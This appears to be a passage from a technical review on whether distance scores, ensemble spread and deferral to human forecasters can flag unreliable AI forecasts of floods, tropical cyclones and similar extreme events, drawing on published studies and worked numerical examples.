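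Jeong and colleagues warn that the score assumes roughly elliptical training data. In a separate check, they used an earlier version of their network and measured the distance of the true accident, as simulated by MAAP. The rank correlation between distance and error was 0.70 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.79 for a nearest-neighbour distance, which doesn't assume Gaussian data. The link between distance and error therefore doesn't depend on that assumption, and a score without it might work better. The correlation for the Mahalanobis distance was still 0.55 after they controlled for measures of the accident's severity, so severity alone doesn't explain it.

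They also warn that a wrong forecast can stay close to the training states, as the too-weak cyclone forecasts did in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Scoring the forecast can detect a run that starts normally and drifts into unusual conditions, but not one that stays normal when it shouldn't.

All the test accidents came from the same set of simulations as the training accidents. The study therefore shows that distance can identify difficult cases among accidents like those used in training, but not how the score would behave for a different kind of accident or a different reactor. The researchers recommend their network only for offline analysis.

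### Distances on learned features in Earth science

Environmental scientists already use distances to decide where to trust simpler models. A model's area of applicability is the set of inputs for which users can expect its test accuracy to hold. A vegetation map, for example, might leave blank the regions whose climate and soil differ too much from those in the training data. The usual method measures distances between the model's inputs.

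Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, extend the idea to the features of neural networks that classify satellite images. They derive a boundary from the distances between training and calibration samples, compare Euclidean, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, and test whether describing the features by their principal components helps. Their conference abstract reports practical trade-offs between the distances but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show which distance best predicts mistakes. The study also tests classification rather than forecasting.

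The area of applicability is a more useful standard than novelty alone because it can include new regions where the model is still accurate. To draw its boundary properly, researchers have to measure how error grows with distance.

*From Surface Forecasting to Observability Forecasting* (Albughdadi, 2026) describes a network trained to predict when satellites will next get a clear enough view of the ground through cloud. Training penalises departures of the network's 192 features from a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. If the penalty worked perfectly, the Mahalanobis distance would rank inputs exactly as the straight-line distance from the mean does. But the penalty applies only to training inputs, so the features could still behave differently during an event outside the training data. On the OOD test set, a simpler method based on decision trees was more robust overall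 than the network.

There appears to be no published account of an operational weather or flood service using a distance on learned features to flag its forecasts, though a service could be doing so without having described it. There is even less evidence for cyclones, space weather and electricity demand.

Space weather, the effects of solar activity near Earth, would be a hard test. Upendran and Ferdousi (2026) point out in *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* that the largest storms have the fewest training examples, and that the data change over the roughly 11-year solar cycle and whenever instruments change. A detector fitted to quiet years might therefore flag much of the next active period, whether or not the forecasts got worse.

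### Disagreement within an ensemble

Many forecasting systems already produce another warning signal, the spread, which is the disagreement among ensemble members. It requires no assumption about how the features are distributed.

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested the spread on river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. Their model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes daily weather data in sequence and retains information from earlier days. They trained ten copies on data from 1980–2005, each from different random starting weights, and used the average of their predictions as the forecast. They tested the ensemble on data from 2013–2022.

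To see whether the spread matched the size of the errors, they calculated

(standard deviation of the errors) / (s · √(11/10)),

where s is the typical standard deviation between the ten networks. The square root allows for the small number of networks. A result of 1 means that the errors vary as much as the spread suggests, and a result of 2 means that they vary twice as much.

The ratio was 2.1 for the lowest 90% of observed flows and rose steeply for high flows, which are defined in the table from each catchment's own training-period record.

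| Observed flow | Errors relative to spread | Catchment-days |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 5.7 | 100,974 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 | 13,295 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 14.4 | 2,023 |
| Above the training maximum | 17.9 | 603 |

Part of the increase comes from grouping days by observed flow, because the highest observed flows include many days on which the river rose more than anyone could have predicted (the forecaster's dilemma). When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow instead, the ratio in the top tenth was 4.3, compared with 5.8 for the top tenth of observed flows. The ratio of 17.9 might also shrink if days were grouped by predicted flow. Measurements of record floods are also less reliable, because hydrologists often have to extrapolate from river level to flow. Even so, a ratio of 4.3 is about twice the value for ordinary flows, so multiplying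 every spread by one constant can't correct both.

The spread did much better at ranking forecasts. Gallant and Wilson removed forecasts in order of spread, largest first, and measured how quickly the error of the remaining forecasts fell. They compared this with removing the forecasts with the largest actual errors first. The spread scored 0.071 on a measure of the gap between the two error curves, where 0 is perfect. Its ranking got worse in the top tenth of observed flows but remained much better than random.

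A deferral rule only needs a good ranking, so a centre could use the spread to choose which forecasts a person should check. But showing that person the spread as a margin of error during a record flood would be dangerous.

The predicted flow alone ranked the errors nearly as well as the spread did. Forecasts of high flows tend to have larger errors, so a signal can look informative just because it rises with the size of the flood. A distance score could pass an ordinary test for the same reason, since extremes lie far from the mean.

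Other ways of estimating uncertainty may respond better to unfamiliar conditions. *PI3NN* (2021) trains separate networks to produce prediction intervals. The paper used two years of flow from a Colorado catchment for training and the third year, which was unusually wet, for testing. The intervals became much wider in the wet year, while those from competing methods stayed about as narrow as in training. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one wet year in one catchment.

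In weather forecasting, an ensemble's spread depends heavily on the model that produces it. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tested 50-member ensembles made from three deterministic AI models by adding small disturbances to their starting conditions. The choice of model affected ensemble quality more than the choice among four kinds of disturbance, and simple random noise worked about as well as disturbances designed to follow the weather. The models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rainfall. The ensembles performed worse than both the physics-based IFS ensemble and an AI model trained to give probabilities.

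An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. Ten networks with the same design and training data can all produce nearly the same forecast, even when it is far too low. The design of LSTM networks creates a risk of this.

### Features with a ceiling

As the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) showed earlier, bounded features can make a record storm look too much like a smaller one. LSTMs have such features by design. Each unit of an LSTM has a memory value, called its cell state c, and an output h, which serves as one of the network's features. On day t,

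c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t).

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the unit keeps, takes in and passes on. The new information g lies between −1 and 1. Every feature h therefore lies between −1 and 1, however much rain falls.

A network that forecasts w·h + b then can't forecast more than b plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) calculates this maximum for an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments. It was 73 mm of water per day over the catchment's area, so the network could not have reproduced the largest flow in its training data, which was 183 mm per day.

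Baste and colleagues then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years, according to Swiss statistics. As rainfall increased, the LSTM predicted that a smaller share of it would become river flow. A hybrid model, in which a network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, did not show this decline.

The levelling-off of tanh was only part of the cause. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when tanh(c) reached 0.9 in size, and the network did not fully saturate, particularly in one-day storms. One reason is that i·g is always below 1, so a cell state can rise by less than 1 in a day. A unit that starts at zero therefore can't get above tanh(1) = 0.76 in one day, whatever the rainfall. They also found that the gates kept much of the information about the extreme rain out of the cell states.

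Bounded features also limit the Mahalanobis distance. With D features between −1 and 1, the squared distance can't exceed 4D/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. For 64 features and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.01, the limit is 25,600, which is far above any likely threshold, so the distance can still flag an unusual storm. But it may increase very little between a large storm and a much larger one.

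Suppose one unit takes in new information g = tanh(rain/50 mm), starts from a cell state of 0 and has its input and output gates fully open. A 100 mm storm gives a feature value of 0.746, and a 1,000 mm storm gives 0.762. If this feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data, the squared distances are 55.7 and 58.0. If the feature were proportional to rainfall, the second squared distance would be a hundred times the first. A developer who sets the threshold at 60 to accept several 100 mm storms in the training data therefore also accepts the 1,000 mm storm.

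No published test appears to have measured distances on LSTM features as storms grow, so how much this matters in practice has to be inferred. Baste and colleagues found a weak response to extreme rain, which suggests that it could matter. If the features that determine the forecast hardly respond to the extra rain, a distance on those features may hardly change either. Other features might still change, and a change along a low-variance direction could raise the score sharply.

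The ceiling differs between LSTMs. Baste and colleagues reduced the problem with more units and with a larger, more varied training set, but neither guaranteed realistic forecasts. Jankowfsky, Kumar and colleagues, in *Investigating the Upper Limit of ML-Based Stochastic Discharge Simulations*, cite their earlier finding that LSTMs extrapolate well to artificial rainfall if the training set is large enough. A centre can check its model by multiplying the rainfall in past storms by two, five and ten and plotting the distance against rainfall. If the curve flattens, the centre could score the rainfall as well as the features, since rainfall has no such ceiling.

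### A test that would settle the question

The missing experiment would compare error with distance separately for ordinary and extreme cases. A single figure for all forecasts can hide whether a detector does more than recognise large events. Suppose two detectors screen the same 1,000 forecasts, 900 ordinary and 100 extreme. The table shows how many forecasts in each group are wrong.

| Group | Detector A | Detector B |
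|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, flagged | None flagged | 10 of 60 |
| Ordinary, accepted | 36 of 900 | 26 of 840 |
| Extreme, flagged | 40 of 100 | 30 of 40 |
| Extreme, accepted | None accepted | 10 of 60 |

Each detector flags 100 forecasts and catches 40 of the 76 wrong ones, so their overall performance is the same. Detector A flags every extreme and nothing else, which a forecaster could do from the predicted river level alone. Detector B separates good forecasts from bad ones among both the extremes and the other forecasts, and a distance score would have to be shown to do this too.

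Researchers should group forecasts by the predicted size of the event, because a forecasting centre knows the prediction before it acts. Grouping by observed size would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, but those results would be worth reporting separately, since a model may predict an ordinary day before a record flood. Researchers would also have to define a wrong forecast in advance, and the definition should match the decision being made. In the nuclear study, the same score looked useful when judged on overall fit but nearly useless when judged on peak temperature.

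Within each group, they could compare four signals: the distance of the starting features, the distance of the predicted states, the ensemble spread and the predicted size of the event. The predicted size is the baseline that the other three should outperform. Running a second forecasting model on the same cases would also help. If both models have large errors whenever the distance is large, the weather may have been hard to predict, and sending the case to another forecaster might not help much.

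Gallant and Wilson's set-up already has most of what is needed to test whether a large distance identifies the forecasts that will be wrong, including fixed training-period thresholds and ten trained networks. Someone could add a distance on the LSTM features without retraining the networks.

The hardest part would be finding enough independent extreme events. With 20 good and 20 bad forecasts of such events, a useless score would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average but could easily reach 0.65 by chance. Many catchment-days come from the same few storms, so even the 603 record days in the Canadian test may represent far fewer independent events.

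## Does handing flagged forecasts to a human improve them?

Deferring a forecast helps only if the human's version is better by enough to justify the time it takes. For an input x, a forecasting centre should defer when

E[L_M | x] > E[L_H | x] + c,

where L_M is the loss from acting on the model's forecast, L_H is the loss from acting on the human's, and c is the cost of the human's time. All three need the same units, such as money lost to flood damage and needless evacuations.

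At best, a distance score rises with the model's expected loss without estimating its size, and there is little evidence that it does even this in forecasting. It gives no information about how well a human forecaster would do on the same case or what else that forecaster could be doing.

Suppose two flood forecasts have the same distance score, and a review costs 10 units. For the first, the model's expected loss is 50 and the forecaster's is 45, so a review would save only 5 units, less than it costs. For the second, the model's expected loss is 30 and the forecaster's is 10, so a review would save 20 units and the centre should defer the forecast. Even a perfect estimate of the model's error wouldn't be enough to choose between them, because the model's expected loss is lower on the forecast that should be deferred.

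### Twelve reviews in a shift

In practice, c depends on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose a centre issues 300 forecasts per shift, and a forecaster has time to review 12. Ten of the 300 contain a serious mistake that a review would correct. The detector flags 40 forecasts, including 8 of those 10. The other 32 flags count as false alarms here because those forecasts are already good. Some come from severe storms that the model handles well, and others from harmless oddities in the data.

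| How the forecaster chooses 12 cases | Costly mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| At random from the 40 flags | 2.4 on average |
| Largest distance first, when ten well-forecast storms top the list | 2 at most |
| At random from 16 flags, after a better detector removes 24 false alarms | 6 on average |
| Largest expected benefit first, from all 300 forecasts | 10 |

Raising the threshold until only 12 flags remain would shorten the queue, but the forecaster would review the same 12 forecasts as when starting from the largest distance and working down the full list. If well-forecast storms have the largest distances, they take up the forecaster's time at any threshold. The last row assumes perfect knowledge of the benefit of each review, which no centre has, but it shows that the detector should rank forecasts by that benefit.

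In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model that sorts photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti into those with an animal and those without. The model defers to a person when its score falls within a certain range. They chose the range that made the model and people together most accurate on past images, using labels from volunteers, while limiting the share of deferred images to reflect staffing limits. Unlike a distance threshold, this rule accounts for how accurately people label the images.

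They chose to defer 1% of images, which would leave people about 1,000 images a month to check instead of 109,000, or about 3 hours of work instead of 302. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept, but it kept so many that they contained roughly 85% of its mistakes, which reviewing the deferred images could not correct.

### Do forecasters do better on extremes?

Tropical cyclones that intensify rapidly, with wind speed rising by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in 24 hours, allow a direct comparison between AI models and human forecasters. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, compared their forecasts of maximum wind speed for storms in 2025, averaged over lead times from 12 hours to seven days.

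They tested the raw output of AIFS, the European Centre's AI model, and AIFS-TC, which adds a learned correction to it. They also tested FNV3, a Google DeepMind model trained specifically for cyclones, and the official forecasts made by human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. The table covers the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the only basins with official forecasts. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low on average.

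| System | Mean error, all cases | Bias, all cases | Mean error, rapid intensification | Bias, rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw AIFS | 35.3 knots | −35.3 | 71.1 knots | −71.1 |
| AIFS-TC | 11.0 | −3.2 | 20.9 | −19.5 |
| FNV3 | 10.7 | −4.5 | 23.8 | −23.0 |
| Official forecast | 10.7 | +0.6 | 20.1 | −19.7 |

Replacing the raw AIFS forecast with the official one would cut the average error during rapid intensification by 51 knots. Replacing the corrected forecast would cut it by only 0.8 knots, and the differences between the last three systems are not statistically significant. The case for deferral therefore depends heavily on whether the centre has already corrected its model's known errors.

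The correction also needs few resources. It combines decision trees with small neural networks that learn from AIFS's errors in 2016–2024, and training counted errors during rapid intensification twice. A coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours from one scientist's instructions.

Allen and colleagues attribute the raw model's errors to a grid too coarse to represent a cyclone's core and to training that blurs sharp features, so unfamiliar inputs were probably not the main cause. Both problems affect strong cyclones whether or not the training data contain similar ones. A distance score could therefore miss the errors completely, but comparing past forecasts with observed winds would reveal them.

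All four systems forecast winds that were too low during rapid intensification. For the official forecasts, the bias was almost as large as the mean error, so nearly all of the error came from forecasts that were too low. Some of this bias results from selecting cases by what the storm later did, another instance of the forecaster's dilemma. Over all cases, the official forecasts were slightly too high on average. Raw AIFS forecasts were far too low both during rapid intensification and over all cases, so selection can't explain their bias.

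The results measure human judgement guided by an ensemble of physics-based models. The forecasters also worked to an earlier deadline than AIFS-TC and FNV3, which put them at a slight disadvantage, but retraining AIFS-TC to allow for a 12-hour delay did not change the results significantly.

Choosing between human and model case by case could also help when their average errors are equal. If AIFS-TC did well on one storm and the forecasters on another, a rule that picked the better forecast each time would beat both. On Bondi and colleagues' camera images, individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate and the model 97.2%, but always choosing whichever was right would have reached 99.4%. The cyclone averages don't show how much this could reduce forecast errors, or whether distance could help make the choice.

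### What forecasters' discussions add

Forecasters can also contribute to a forecast without taking it over. The National Hurricane Center publishes written discussions of each storm, in which forecasters interpret observations, compare models and explain their own forecast. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this text helps a neural network predict changes in intensity.

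The study used 637 Atlantic and eastern North Pacific storms from 2002–2023 and kept the last two seasons for testing. The basic network received 13 numerical predictors, including the storm's current wind speed, its central pressure and measures of the surrounding atmosphere. A second version also received the discussion, encoded by a language model. With five trained copies of each version averaged, adding the discussion reduced the mean error of 24-hour wind forecasts from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, an improvement of 0.99 knots (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.70).

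Human judgement is only part of the reason for the improvement. Forecasters issue most discussions three hours after the time of the numerical inputs, so the text can contain newer observations. It also summarises physics-based forecasts that the network did not otherwise receive. Azizi and colleagues removed the table containing the official forecast, but the remaining text could still mention predicted intensities. They caution against treating the result as a test of real-time forecasting.

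A test for signs of personal judgement separated discussions containing first-person statements, such as "I think", from those without them. Adding text reduced the error in the much larger group without such statements. In the small first-person group, it slightly increased the error, but the difference was too uncertain to interpret. Forecasters can exercise judgement without writing "I", so this test is weak evidence of how much judgement contributes.

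Rapid intensification remained difficult to predict even with the text. The network's 90% prediction intervals contained the true change less than 90% of the time in these cases, and it underpredicted the largest changes in Hurricane Otis. The discussions seem to help with ordinary storms, but there is no sign that they solve the problem of rapid intensification, where a centre would most want human help.

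### How people respond to a deferred case

Two experiments from 2021 examined how people behave when they work with an AI system. Both predate today's AI systems, and neither tested forecasters.

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and asked them whether each of 80 camera images contained an animal. The model had deferred all of these images, and the researchers chose them so that it was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions, which varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they were told its prediction. The figures are the participants' accuracy, and the two in the right-hand column are approximate because they are calculated from the reported averages.

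| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy, perhaps because they took this as a sign that the image was hard and looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. When the message gave only the prediction and the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing and 8.7 percentage points below accuracy on the same images with no message. Correct predictions raised accuracy by only 5.1 points.

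The difference probably arose because people and the model found the same images hard. With no message, participants already agreed with 69.6% of the model's correct predictions, which left little room for improvement. They agreed with only 44.9% of its wrong ones, so seeing a wrong prediction could change more of their answers.

Deferral is also limited because people and the model tend to find the same images hard. When participants did not see the model's predictions, they were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred. If the participants' accuracy carried over to that mix, they would be right on about 60% of those images, and having them review every deferred image would raise the whole system's accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points. The project's regular volunteers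 might do better than the participants, who had just learned the task.

A flag might also help less in daily use than in the study, where participants saw 80 images in one sitting and the model had actually deferred all of them. A forecaster who has checked hundreds of false alarms may stop looking as carefully. Hiding the model's prediction is harder in forecasting, because forecasters normally start from model output. A centre could ask them to write down their own forecast for a flagged case before seeing the model's, but it would need to test whether this helps. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern on every task. When they gave the survey to two people who work with the Serengeti images, being told about the deferral helped both, but the other effects differed slightly.

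Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, compared people's performance with AI's on ID and OOD cases. The study had three tasks, each with 1,296 online participants. In two of them, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. The AI was trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, so younger defendants were OOD. In the third task, participants identified a person's profession from a short biography, and biographies shorter than any in the training data were OOD. The table gives the accuracy of unassisted people and of the AI alone.

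| Task | People, ID | AI, ID | People, OOD | AI, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On OOD cases, people were slightly more accurate than the AI in the pretrial task and slightly less accurate in the reoffending task. They did this well relative to the AI only because its accuracy fell further than theirs. Deferring every OOD case to an unaided person would have raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in the pretrial task and lowered it in the other two. In the third task, people were more accurate on OOD cases than on ID ones, but still much less accurate than the AI.

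When participants were given AI predictions and explanations, they were less accurate than the AI alone on in-distribution cases in every task, and never significantly more accurate than it on out-of-distribution cases. In the tasks about defendants, participants rated interactive explanations as more useful than static ones, but the interactive explanations did not make them more accurate. A centre therefore shouldn't judge a warning display by whether its forecasters like it.

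In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the AI's mistakes less often on OOD cases than on ID ones. The difference also appeared among participants who received no AI assistance, so at least some of it must come from people and the AI making different mistakes on younger defendants, rather than from participants recognizing when the AI was unreliable. Liu and colleagues varied the explanations but did not test a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a flag would have helped.

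### Takeover, automatic switching and fallback predictions

A person can also watch the system continuously and take over when something goes wrong, without waiting for a flag. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with robots that learn from human demonstrations. When the operator sees that the robot is heading toward a failure, they press a trigger, steer the robot back and release control. The system records the correction, which the researchers use to retrain the robot.

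In a rice-scooping task, a robot trained on 60 full demonstrations moved an average of 41.0 grams in 45 seconds. One trained on 20 full demonstrations and 40 corrections moved 49.2 grams, using a little over half the demonstration time. Forecasters' corrections of flagged cases could also serve as training data, so part of a review's value might come later, once the model is trained on them. However, an operator who has to supervise constantly saves no time.

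Moletta and colleagues let the operator decide when to take over and computed the Mahalanobis distance afterwards, on features of the camera images and the robot's position. In one trial with the weakest robot, the distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon left the bowl and the robot got stuck. For the two best robots, it started near 40 and stayed much lower, but it also peaked when they stopped abruptly at the end of the trial and the camera shook. Those two robots had similar distances even though one moved more rice. The distance helped identify a stuck robot but didn't reliably predict how well a robot would do.

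*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes switching between two controllers of a simulated particle accelerator without a human operator. One is a learned controller that sets the strengths of 22 magnets quickly but may fail in conditions it hasn't seen. The other, extremum seeking, makes small changes and keeps adjusting according to the measured beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator, but it can be slow and may settle on a poor solution.

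A neural network compresses each beam profile into three numbers, and the system switches to extremum seeking when their squared Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. The distance rose as the researchers moved one magnet up to a metre from its original position. This shows that the distance responds to a displaced magnet, but not that switching to extremum seeking improves the beam.

The change can also be gradual. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, point out that even a perfect OOD score doesn't indicate what to predict once the model is no longer trustworthy. Their method requires the developer to specify a fallback and then mixes the two predictions:

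p(y | x) = T(x) · p_model(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) · p_fallback(y | x).

The weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as the distance grows. A small network learns the rate of this decrease using in-distribution (ID) data that the model did not train on. No data therefore supports the learned weight at distances greater than those in that set.

By default, the fallback for a numerical forecast is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the model's predictions over the training data. This would be dangerous in flood forecasting. Suppose a model predicts a river flow of 900 cubic metres per second with a standard deviation of 100, and its training predictions have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 80. If the distance score weights the model's forecast and the fallback equally, the combined forecast has a mean of 500. Its standard deviation of about 410 reflects the uncertainty,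 but the mean has moved far towards an ordinary day's flow when a record flood may be coming.

Ziomek and colleagues allow developers to use domain knowledge in the fallback, and a physics-based model is the natural choice in forecasting. If such a model predicts 1,000 cubic metres per second with a standard deviation of 200, the combined forecast in the example has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of about 166. A centre that already runs both kinds of model can switch between them or mix them with almost no extra computation and without taking up a forecaster's time.

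Switching to a physics-based model does not always improve the forecast. The physics-based IFS came closer than two AI ensembles to the strongest cyclone winds in the first days of the forecast, but several AI ensembles scored better on record heat. The same switch could therefore improve cyclone forecasts and make heatwave forecasts worse. Before automating the switch, a centre should compare both models' past errors on the cases its detector would have flagged, separately for each kind of event.
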